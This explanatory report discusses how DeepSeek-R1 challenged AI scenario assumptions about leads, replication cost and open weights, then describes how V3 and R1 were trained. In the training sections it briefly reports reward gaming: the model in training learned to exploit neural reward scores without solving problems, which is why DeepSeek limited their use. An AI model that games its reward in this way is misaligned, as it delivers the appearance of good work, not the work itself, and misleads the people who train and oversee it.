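# DeepSeek-R1 and the revision of AI scenario assumptions about replication cost

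## Lead, replication cost and open weights in AI scenarios

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It roughly matched o1, which the American company OpenAI had unveiled four months earlier, on mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download it. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) gives the reported training cost of V3, the model R1 was built on, as about $5.6 million, a fiftieth of what comparable models had cost. People who write scenarios of advanced AI took notice because the release cast doubt on three assumptions in many of their scenarios: that the United States had a long lead, that catching up was expensive, and that strong open models were either American or disappearing.

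### Terms

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. Its costs include training and inference, which can change independently. Training is the computation that sets the model's weights (or parameters), the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the developer pays for it once. Inference is the computation of running the finished model, and someone pays for it with every answer. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 study of US AI policy, reports that DeepSeek offered R1 at roughly 4% of OpenAI's price for o1. That price was for inference, so it does not show how much R1 cost to train.

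A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper, describes how the company trained such a model mainly with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers can improve the answers of reasoning models through longer inference as well as more training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, credit this use of extra computing power with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

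An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. "Open source" is a stronger claim because it implies that the training data and training pipeline are also available. Most models called open source come without them, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied.

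Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Export controls here are the US rules that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022.

A scenario describes one way AI might develop, which its author need not consider the most likely, while a forecast commits its author to a date or a probability. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, offered both in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published a week after R1 came out. He forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026–2027. He then sketched two scenarios for those years: a "bipolar" world in which China obtains millions of chips and also builds such systems, and a "unipolar" world in which only the United States and its allies have them. He gave no odds for either.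 Events can prove his forecast wrong, but can only show which scenario was closer to what happened.

### What a follower pays for

Replication cost is what a later developer must spend to match a capability that another developer has already reached. When people talk about the cost of a model they often mean only the final-run cost, the price of the computing time for the training run that produced the released version. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, work it out for the research group Epoch AI from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run:

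$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

The H800, a chip that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Denain and Wu assume that the main part of training uses 15 to 35% of that peak and that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. Under these assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations costs $12 million to $56 million, so cost estimates for a run of the same size can differ nearly fivefold.

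Experiments usually cost more than the final training run they lead to. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million.

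Staff costs are extra. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The formula above uses an hourly rental price, which assumes that a cluster is available to rent. A developer that owns its chips has to buy the whole cluster first, and export controls may bar anyone from selling one to a Chinese developer.

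The leader's knowledge differs from the other items because access to it mostly reduces their cost. A follower can read the leader's papers, hear rumours, train on the leader's outputs, or learn that something is possible and stop exploring alternatives. Some of this happens fast. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months. Five days after R1's release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology described applying a similar recipe to a model about a hundredth of its size. Mercer and colleagues report that training on 8,000 practice problems doubled that model's score on AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, from 16.7% to 33.3%. R1 itself scored 79.8%, so the method had spread within a week without R1's level of capability.

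The spending figures also suggest that followers save less than one might think. If they could skip exploration, final training runs should take up a much larger share of their budgets than of OpenAI's. MiniMax's share fits this pattern at about twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is nearly the same as OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a firm conclusion.

### How the price falls with time

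Suppose that the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* each year. If the leader paid *C*, a follower who arrives *t* years later pays

$$C_t = \frac{C}{g^{\,t}}$$

With *C* = $100 million, *g* = 4 and a delay of nine months, the divisor is 4^0.75, or about 2.8, and the follower pays about $35 million. The saving comes from the ordinary progress of the field and requires no special talent from the follower.

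The value of 4 is Amodei's guess for early 2025. Two older cases give similar values. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which makes *g* about 3.8. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price, which makes *g* about 3.2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares three estimates, all between just under 3 and 4.

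Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong post, specifically considers how much less computation later models needed to match earlier ones. It estimates a factor of about 20, with a range from 2 to 200. Both estimates cover only computation, so cheaper chips would reduce the cost further.

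By the same formula, a follower who can spend only 1/*k* of the leader's budget has to wait ln *k* / ln *g* years. The last column below gives this wait for a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget.

| *g* per year | Source of the value | Cost after nine months, if the leader paid $100 million | Wait on a tenth of the leader's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Low end in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | $44 million | 25 months |
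| 4 | Amodei | $35 million | 20 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI | $18 million | 12 months |
| 20 | *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* | $11 million | 9 months |

The bottom row is the least reliable. The post's separate estimates for different score levels range from about 2 to about 30,000, and a commenter objected that later models are more likely to have been trained specifically for the tests. The author accepted this as an important limitation but still held that 3 is too low for followers, and the commenter agreed that it is.

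The choice of cost layer, whether to count only the training run or the experiments too, can matter more than the choice of *g*. Suppose the leader spent $900 million on experiments before a $100 million training run, a ratio like OpenAI's. With *g* at 4, a follower could do the training run nine months later for $35 million. If it needed no experiments, that would be its whole cost, or 3.5% of the leader's total. If it had to experiment in the same proportion, it would spend about $350 million in total but could still truthfully report a $35 million training run.

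The formula also leaves out many other factors, including jumps in progress such as the development of reasoning models. Amodei argued that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on the new kind of training was still enough for huge gains, so for a while several companies could build good reasoning models if they already had a strong base model. He expected that window to close as everyone spent more.

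The value of *g* also differs between developers. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to innovations that help more at larger scale. In one of its experiments, Epoch AI reports, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The experiments were tiny compared with the training of real models, but if the pattern holds at that scale, a developer on a small budget gains less efficiency from the same innovation.

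The formula also leaves out time. A follower who learned the leader's whole recipe on release day would still need to do a training run, which takes three months in Epoch AI's example, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. The formula covers only training costs, so it misses the cost a follower moves to inference by having its own model generate text for ten times as long to match a reasoning model's score.

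### Why cheaper replication need not end a lead

Falling costs help the leader as well. Pilz and colleagues set this out in a small model. A developer invests *i* dollars in training. Hardware turns the dollars into operations at a rate that improves over time (the function *f_h*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance *p*, also at an improving rate (*f_a*):

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

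Performance rises with investment, and the curve relating the two shifts upward every year. The investment needed for a given level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They use the term performance effect for the rise in what a given investment can achieve, which also benefits the developer with the most money. In their illustration, a large investor reaches a capability first, a mid-sized company reaches it a step later, and an individual a step after that. By then the large investor has a more advanced capability.

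A follower can therefore reproduce last year's model for a fraction of the price and still be as far behind as before. The wait in the table stays the same as long as *g* and the ratio of budgets don't change. A higher *g* shortens the wait, and a leader who raises spending faster than the followers lengthens it. Amodei expected leaders to do that, putting every saving into smarter models at the same huge cost or more. He has been right about spending so far. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Our latest work*.

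The argument holds only if the best systems can still improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has improved them very little since, so anyone can match the leaders. The basic version of the argument also assumes that all developers share the same efficiency gains and use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, as Pilz and colleagues say, frontier developers have grown reluctant to publish their methods, which widens the gap. Some companies release their weights, so others can use those models without paying to train them.

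### What these assumptions decide in a scenario

In AI scenarios, a lead mostly gives a developer time. A developer twelve months ahead can pause for six months to test a dangerous system and still be first, but one with a three-month lead would lose it unless its rival paused too. The length of the lead also limits how long everyone else has to prepare. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's defences depend on how long a harmful capability stays with the large investors who discover it before it reaches careless or malicious users.

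Replication cost determines how many others can match the leader once its lead has run out. If replication costs a billion dollars, only some large companies and states can do it, and a treaty among them is at least imaginable. Universities and criminal groups can join them if the cost falls to five million. The cost also affects whether the leader can raise money. Rhodium Group identified several assumptions behind US policy in January 2025, including that American companies could protect multi-billion-dollar investments from free-riding rivals. It doubted this after R1, because OpenAI's advantage from o1 had been short-lived and the company had already lost $5 billion in 2024. A scenario writer who assumes that copying is cheap therefore has to explain who would keep funding frontier models.

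Open weights affect both lead and replication cost. Once a model is published, anyone can obtain its capability for the cost of running it, so the relevant lag for the whole world is that of the best open model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that this lag was a year or less in 2025 for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. The origin of open models therefore matters in a scenario about governance. If the strong ones all come from American companies, the US government can restrict them or the companies can decide to stop publishing them, but if several Chinese companies publish them, they remain available during an American pause.

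In Amodei's essay, which of his two worlds comes about depends on whether China gets millions of chips, and open weights play no part. Yet in his unipolar world, a single open release of a frontier model would give everyone the same model. The side with more chips would still have an advantage because it could run many more copies, but scenario writers disagree about how much that advantage matters.

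## What forecasters assumed before January 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner came closest to stating all three assumptions together. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. *Situational Awareness*, the book-length essay he released on 4 June 2024, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as humans, could arrive by 2027. Lawfare pointed out that he was also raising money for an investment fund based on that thesis.

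### The price of staying in front

Aschenbrenner's cost forecast extrapolated a single trend, the roughly tenfold growth every two years in the computing power used to train leading systems. In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he started from the cluster that trained GPT-4, which he estimated cost about $500 million. He projected that the largest training cluster would cost tens of billions of dollars around 2026, hundreds of billions around 2028 and over $1 trillion around 2030, when it would need more than 20% of US electricity production. He thought AGI would probably take a cluster costing $100 billion or less.

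People often quoted $100 million as the cost of GPT-4, which he considered a mistake because that figure covers only about three months' rent of the cluster. Nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and a developer also needs it for experiments, failed runs and other models. He based his own figure on two rough calculations with similar results. The first was the cost of renting 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips at $1 an hour for two to three years. The second was the cost of buying the equivalent of 10,000 newer H100 chips at $25,000 each, doubled to cover the rest of the data centre.

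Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, did the accounting more carefully for Epoch AI and Stanford University. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so their main method charges a training run for the value its chips lose while they work on it:

$$\text{hardware cost} \approx \text{value per chip at the start} \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8760} \times 0.32$$

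The figure 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the annual depreciation rate. Because the rate applies to a chip's remaining value, the chip loses about 28% of its value over a year. Using a chip for three months adds about 8% of its value to the cost of a training run. The estimate for GPT-4, including electricity, is $40 million, although the hardware would have cost $800 million to buy.

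| What the figure for GPT-4 covers | Estimate | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Value the hardware lost during the final run, plus electricity | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Rent for the chips during the final run | $100 million | Common figure that Aschenbrenner rejects |
| The cluster over two to three years | $500 million | Aschenbrenner |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

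Estimates of GPT-4's cost differ by a factor of 20, so later comparisons with DeepSeek's $5.6 million could differ by just as much, depending on which estimate was used.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that growth continued, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, and only the best-funded organisations could pay for one. Amodei had predicted a faster rise, saying that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024.

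Their allowance for experiments now looks low. They assumed that developing a model takes, in total, between 1.2 and 4 times the computing used in the final training run, whereas Denain and Wu's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies a factor of about ten. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Denain and Wu count all of the company's research. Still, someone using the best public figures of 2024 would have underestimated how much of a leader's spending a follower might avoid.

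The cost of training frontier models can also rise while the cost of matching older ones falls. Suppose the largest training run becomes 2.4 times as expensive in a year while the cost of a fixed capability falls fourfold, as Amodei guessed. A follower can then match last year's best model for a quarter of its original cost, or about a tenth of what the leader now spends. Cottier and colleagues' claim was only about frontier models. Extending it to replication cost requires assuming that the follower has to repeat the leader's work at the leader's prices.

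### A lead that depended on secrets

Aschenbrenner expected followers to miss out on the savings from better algorithms because the leading companies, which had once published their methods for anyone to use, had largely stopped by 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* he estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2. At that rate, a follower who learns none of the leader's improvements for *t* years needs 10^(0.5*t*) times as much computing to keep up, which is 10 times as much after two years and 100 times after four.

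In *Lock Down the Labs*, he expected American companies to have roughly this advantage, "a moat worth 10x, 100x, or more". Export controls seemed minor by comparison, since he thought they raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold. He also argued that developers were running out of internet text to train on, so scaling up the old kind of model would stop working. Getting past this "data wall" would take a new method, perhaps built on reinforcement learning or synthetic data. He thought a few American companies were already inventing one and that China would be stuck without it.

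He expected American companies to be years ahead if they guarded their secrets, but he predicted that they would fail to and would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he rates Chinese models as at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies. The Chinese model Yi-Large had reached GPT-4's class more than a year after GPT-4. But most of his discussion of China explains how it could compete. Chinese factories could already make chips good enough for AI, at two to three times the cost for the same performance, and in a decade China had built about as much new electricity generating capacity as the United States had in total.

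R1 is awkward for this argument because reinforcement learning was on his list of likely secrets. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months after OpenAI unveiled it. Aschenbrenner had considered at length what would happen if the secrets held and what would happen if China stole them. He gave little attention to the possibility that a Chinese company would work out a method for itself and then publish it. (OpenAI did later accuse DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, which is closer to the theft he had in mind.)

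He had given some of the reasons to expect it. In a footnote, he wrote that Chinese developers already knew how to run large-scale training, and that someone could pass on the rest of the recipe in a one-hour call. He was responding to the argument that stolen secrets would be useless to China without the hands-on experience of the engineers who had developed them. A capable team might well rediscover a recipe that short, especially once a finished product had shown that it worked.

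### Open models a year behind

He argued that open models had kept up because the recipe was public, and that now it no longer was, "open source will have a much harder time competing". He admitted that the open models of mid-2024 were pretty good, but expected them to fall further behind.

Time reported in November 2024 that Epoch AI had studied hundreds of models released since 2018 and found that the best open ones trailed the best closed ones by about a year. The clearest example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which matched the capabilities of the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after that model came out. Ben Cottier, who led the research, did not support the idea that open models were fading. Time suggested that the gap could shrink if Meta released Llama 4 openly, as most people expected it to.

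A year's lag gave governments time to study a capability before anyone could download it. Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos told Time that if the gap kept widening, regulators could concentrate on closed models, where any danger would appear first. If it narrowed, they would have to think much harder about open models, because no single company controls what happens to them. In October 2025, however, Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months on its page *Open-weight models*.

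The assumption that strong open models were American was a fair description of the field for most of this period. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, identifies Meta's Llama-2-70B of 2023 as the first open model to approach the frontier. Chinese developers also borrowed from Meta. Aschenbrenner noted that the Chinese model Yi-34B had almost the same architecture as Llama 2, and Time mentioned that research institutions linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an old Llama model. The Time article gave only one sentence to Alibaba's open models, saying they were reportedly competitive with American ones.

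### People who expected followers to catch up

Pilz and colleagues had already made the case for cheap replication in November 2023, when they described their access effect. They listed industrial espionage among the ways a follower could avoid some of the cost. Their examples of falling costs, however, covered periods of two and four years.

Others thought followers had already caught up. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report 2024* (2024), an annual survey of the field, said the gap between open and proprietary models "appears to be no more" after Llama 3.1 405B. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of a one-year lag, though part of the explanation may be that a year's progress can add only a few points on a test where the best models already score near the maximum. The survey also found that OpenAI's competitors had closed most of the gap with it during the year, until o1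 restored its lead. Fortune's October article on the survey (2024) highlighted prices, reporting that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 76% less per word of output than at its launch in February, and that small models were matching much larger ones on some tasks.

On LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write, *Things that confuse me about the current AI market* asked how so many companies had reached the frontier. According to one reply, everyone in AI research had known how to build a model like Llama a year before it came out but had lacked the $10 million to do it. If that is right, money was the only barrier, and secrecy protected no company's lead. Aschenbrenner held nearly the opposite view, and R1 is stronger evidence against his view than against the reply's. R1 also suggests that the money required was less than most people thought, at least for a developer that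 already had the chips and staff.

What these writers did not foresee was the speed. Nor did they single out a Chinese company as the one that would do it.

### Predictions about China

After R1, the 2025 LessWrong post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collected statements by well-known forum members and accused them of systematically underestimating China. Several of those quoted, and some other readers, objected in the comments. The quoted statements are about quite different things.

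| Who | The statement | Subject | Reply in the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner | Non-Western countries pose no appreciable risk | Capability | Leahy: this was one line from a two-year-old podcast, and the situation has since become worse |
| Eva_B, a forum member | China has neither the resources nor the interest to compete with the US on AGI | Compute and intent | Another member: it is still true that China lacks compute |
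| Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk | China's rulers would prefer narrow AI they can control to general AI (as one commenter read it) | Intent | The same commenter: has anyone shown this to be wrong? |
| garrison, a forum member | There is no evidence that China is racing towards AGI | Intent | garrison: the full passage concerns one report's lack of evidence and does not deny that China might be racing |

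R1 is good evidence against Leahy's statement as a forecast, but the statement may have been accurate as a description of early 2023. Leahy replied that only American companies were stoking the race when he recorded the podcast.

The statements about intent are much harder to refute with a model release. DeepSeek is a private company, so its success is little evidence of whether the Chinese government wants AGI. garrison suggested counting a government as racing if it moves large amounts of computing power into projects that it owns or has contracted. By that standard, neither the Chinese nor the US government was racing in early 2025, although some American companies were. garrison conceded that part of an earlier comment by Gwern Branwen, a widely read essayist on AI, had not held up well, and thought that DeepSeek had made China's leaders more interested in AGI.

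Chinese developers were short of chips, as forecasters had assumed, but R1 weakens the conclusion that the shortage would keep them well behind. One commenter denied that anyone had made this mistake, saying everyone had expected China to be a fast follower. That seems too generous given Aschenbrenner's "years ahead", but it fits Eva_B's statement, which was about competing for AGI, not copying last year's models.

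The collection is also a poor sample of what people on the forum believed. Its compiler chose the quotations after the event, to support an accusation, and listed only one link under the heading for good or open-minded predictions.

### What DeepSeek had already shown

DeepSeek's progress was visible before January 2025. It released DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, a month before *Situational Awareness*, and charged so little for it that larger Chinese companies cut their own prices. On 20 November it made R1-Lite-Preview available to the public on its chat website. DeepSeek reported that the model matched o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September, on mathematics tests. V3 followed on 26 December, with downloadable weights and a paper that gave the $5.6 million training cost.

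R1-Lite-Preview was the best evidence about the lead, since it implied a lag of about two months on the newest kind of model. V3 was more informative about cost. On capability, DeepSeek reported results comparable to GPT-4o's, but on the index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* V3 only equalled Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model nearly ten months older. That is the widest gap the index shows for any leading open model, so at the end of 2024 someone who followed only such overall scores would have had no reason to drop the one-year estimate.

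Few non-specialists seem to have put these signs together. Aschenbrenner's chapter on China discusses Yi and Alibaba's Qwen but never mentions DeepSeek, and neither does Time's article on open models, published about two weeks before R1-Lite-Preview. A commenter on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* recalled that almost nobody had heard of the company before V3. Until then, predicting a Chinese success would have meant predicting that an unknown laboratory would do something great at an unknown time, a forecast that careful people are reluctant to make. The same commenter saw less excuse for the silence between V3 and R1, and guessed that opponents of an international AI race had not wanted to publicize news that might speed it up.

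### The AI Diffusion Framework

The US government also counted on a long lead. On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued its AI Diffusion Framework, which extended export controls on advanced AI chips to the whole world and added controls on the weights of closed frontier models. The framework sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners kept unrestricted access, China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained effectively banned, and all other countries could buy chips up to a cap if they met strict conditions. Large American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States.

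Rhodium Group identified five assumptions behind this policy. It published its list after R1, so these are an outside analyst's inferences about what the officials who wrote the rule believed. The first was that chip controls would hold back Chinese chipmaking and widen the American lead in hardware. The government relied mainly on chips, although Aschenbrenner had thought them a weak barrier and secrets a strong one.

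Rhodium Group saw several weaknesses in the US approach to export controls. Chinese factories could make fairly advanced chips with older equipment, and Dutch and Japanese companies still serviced their machines. The Financial Times had reported that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had doubled the share of usable AI chips on one production line to 40% within a year. But US officials expected the controls to take full effect only as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips became standard outside China by 2026. R1 was not evidence against that expectation, because DeepSeek had assembled its cluster while the controls were still tightening.

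Two of the rule's other assumptions were more vulnerable. The first, which R1's price had already weakened, was that American companies could recover their investments before rivals copied the results. The second was that Washington could confine Chinese AI competition to China. The reasoning was that SMIC would struggle to supply even its domestic customers, so Chinese companies would have no chips for data centres abroad, and the United States could dictate terms to countries that wanted to build them. This treats foreign competition as competition between hardware suppliers. But a company in a middle-tier country can download an openly available model and run it on the American chips it already has, without a Chinese data centre.

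The Framework's controls on weights applied only to closed models. Leaving out open models mattered little while the best of them were American and a year behind the best closed models. DeepSeek published R1's weights a week after the Commerce Department announced the Framework, which was due to take effect on 15 May.

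## How DeepSeek-R1 was built and what it cost

DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model, by further training V3, the general-purpose model it had released a month earlier. About 95% of the computing in the final training runs went into V3, so any account of R1's cost has to begin with V3.

### The base model

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of the model's 61 layers replace the large block of parameters that normally processes every token with 257 smaller blocks, called experts. One expert processes every token. The layer scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. Since the computation needed for training depends on the parameters used, each token takes about an eighteenth of the computation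 it would in a conventional "dense" model of the same size.

This design, a mixture of experts, fails if a few experts receive most of the tokens, because the chips holding the others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small correction to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the correction for experts that had received too many tokens and raised it for those that had received too few.

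DeepSeek also did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so scaling a group of numbers to fit one unusually large one can make the rest less precise. To limit this, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that of the 16-bit versions. Leading American laboratories had already been training in 8 bits for some time, according to the SemiAnalysis report *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

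Another saving was a response to export controls. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China, but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. V3's experts are spread across many machines, and without countermeasures its chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that the chips exchanged data for one batch of text while computing on another. It also sent each token to at most four machines and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle the traffic.

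V3's attention mechanism mostly reduces the cost of inference. A language model keeps a record of every earlier token to refer back to. With V3's dimensions, standard attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 compresses this record to 576 numbers. This is especially useful for a reasoning model, which may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. It also makes reinforcement learning cheaper, since much of that work is generating attempted answers.

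Few of these ideas were new in December 2024. Mercer and colleagues trace the mixture of experts back to a 2020 Google translation model, and DeepSeek had already used its own version, along with the compressed attention, in V2. V3 mainly added engineering that made these ideas work together at scale.

### R1-Zero

Developers usually start teaching a model to reason by training it on worked solutions, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek suspected that human solutions would limit the kinds of reasoning a model could discover, so it first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, without this step. It applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only learned to predict text.

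*DeepSeek-R1* describes training the model on reasoning problems: about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, plus some bugs to fix. A program could check the answer to each. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to score the reasoning, because a model in training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem.

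At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), grades each answer against the others in its group. If the *G* answers to a problem earn rewards *r*₁ to *r_G*, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. (All 16 follow the required format, so the format reward cancels out.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation for other groups gives these values:

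| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | No signal | No signal |

A rare success on a hard problem has a large effect on training, while a problem that the model always or never solves provides no training signal.

Training then adjusts the weights to increase

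$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big]$$

Here *ρ_i* is the probability of answer *i* under the updated model divided by its probability under the model before the update. Raising *J* makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The clip limits how far a single update can shift these probabilities. The last term, with a weight *β* of 0.001, penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

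PPO, the older standard method, trains a second model to estimate how well an answer is going, and that model is usually about as large as the one being trained to answer. GRPO saves memory and computation by doing without the second model. It does not seem to make the trained model better, since PPO came close to GRPO when DeepSeek tuned PPO's settings carefully and compared the two on mathematics problems with a smaller model. The Hong Kong group that applied the recipe to a small model used PPO.

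Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the January 2025 preprint). Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also became longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had trained it to use them. DeepSeek emphasized an "aha moment" when the model began to interrupt itself and reconsider. But "wait" became common only after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, which it says caused a jump in both length and performance. The higher limit may therefore explain at least part of the change.

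The method depends heavily on the base model, because if none of the 16 attempts is correct, there is no success to reinforce. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which never improved much on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It succeeded with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. But a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics scored 22.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary fine-tuned version, so size is not the only factor. DeepSeek had also trained V3-Base on a great deal of mathematics and code, and acknowledged that the training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

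### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, and its training had done little to improve its writing or its answers to general questions. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and built R1 in four stages.

DeepSeek first assembled a few thousand readable examples, called "cold start" data. R1-Zero generated solutions, filters kept the correct and legible ones, V3 rewrote them in a more conversational style, and people checked the results. After fine-tuning a model on these examples, DeepSeek again ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems. It added a reward based on the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

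The third stage was a larger round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek had the model from the second stage answer many problems several times and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, many of them reused from V3, and fine-tuned on the whole set, starting again from V3-Base. DeepSeek finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. It used scores from other neural networks for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400 steps, because the model began to exploit those scores when trained on them for longer.

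The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025), gives scores for each stage.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base fine-tuned on the cold-start data | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
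| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero already had most of R1's mathematical ability, and the later stages mainly made the model useful as a product. They also lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 75.8% for R1-Zero to 71.5% for R1.

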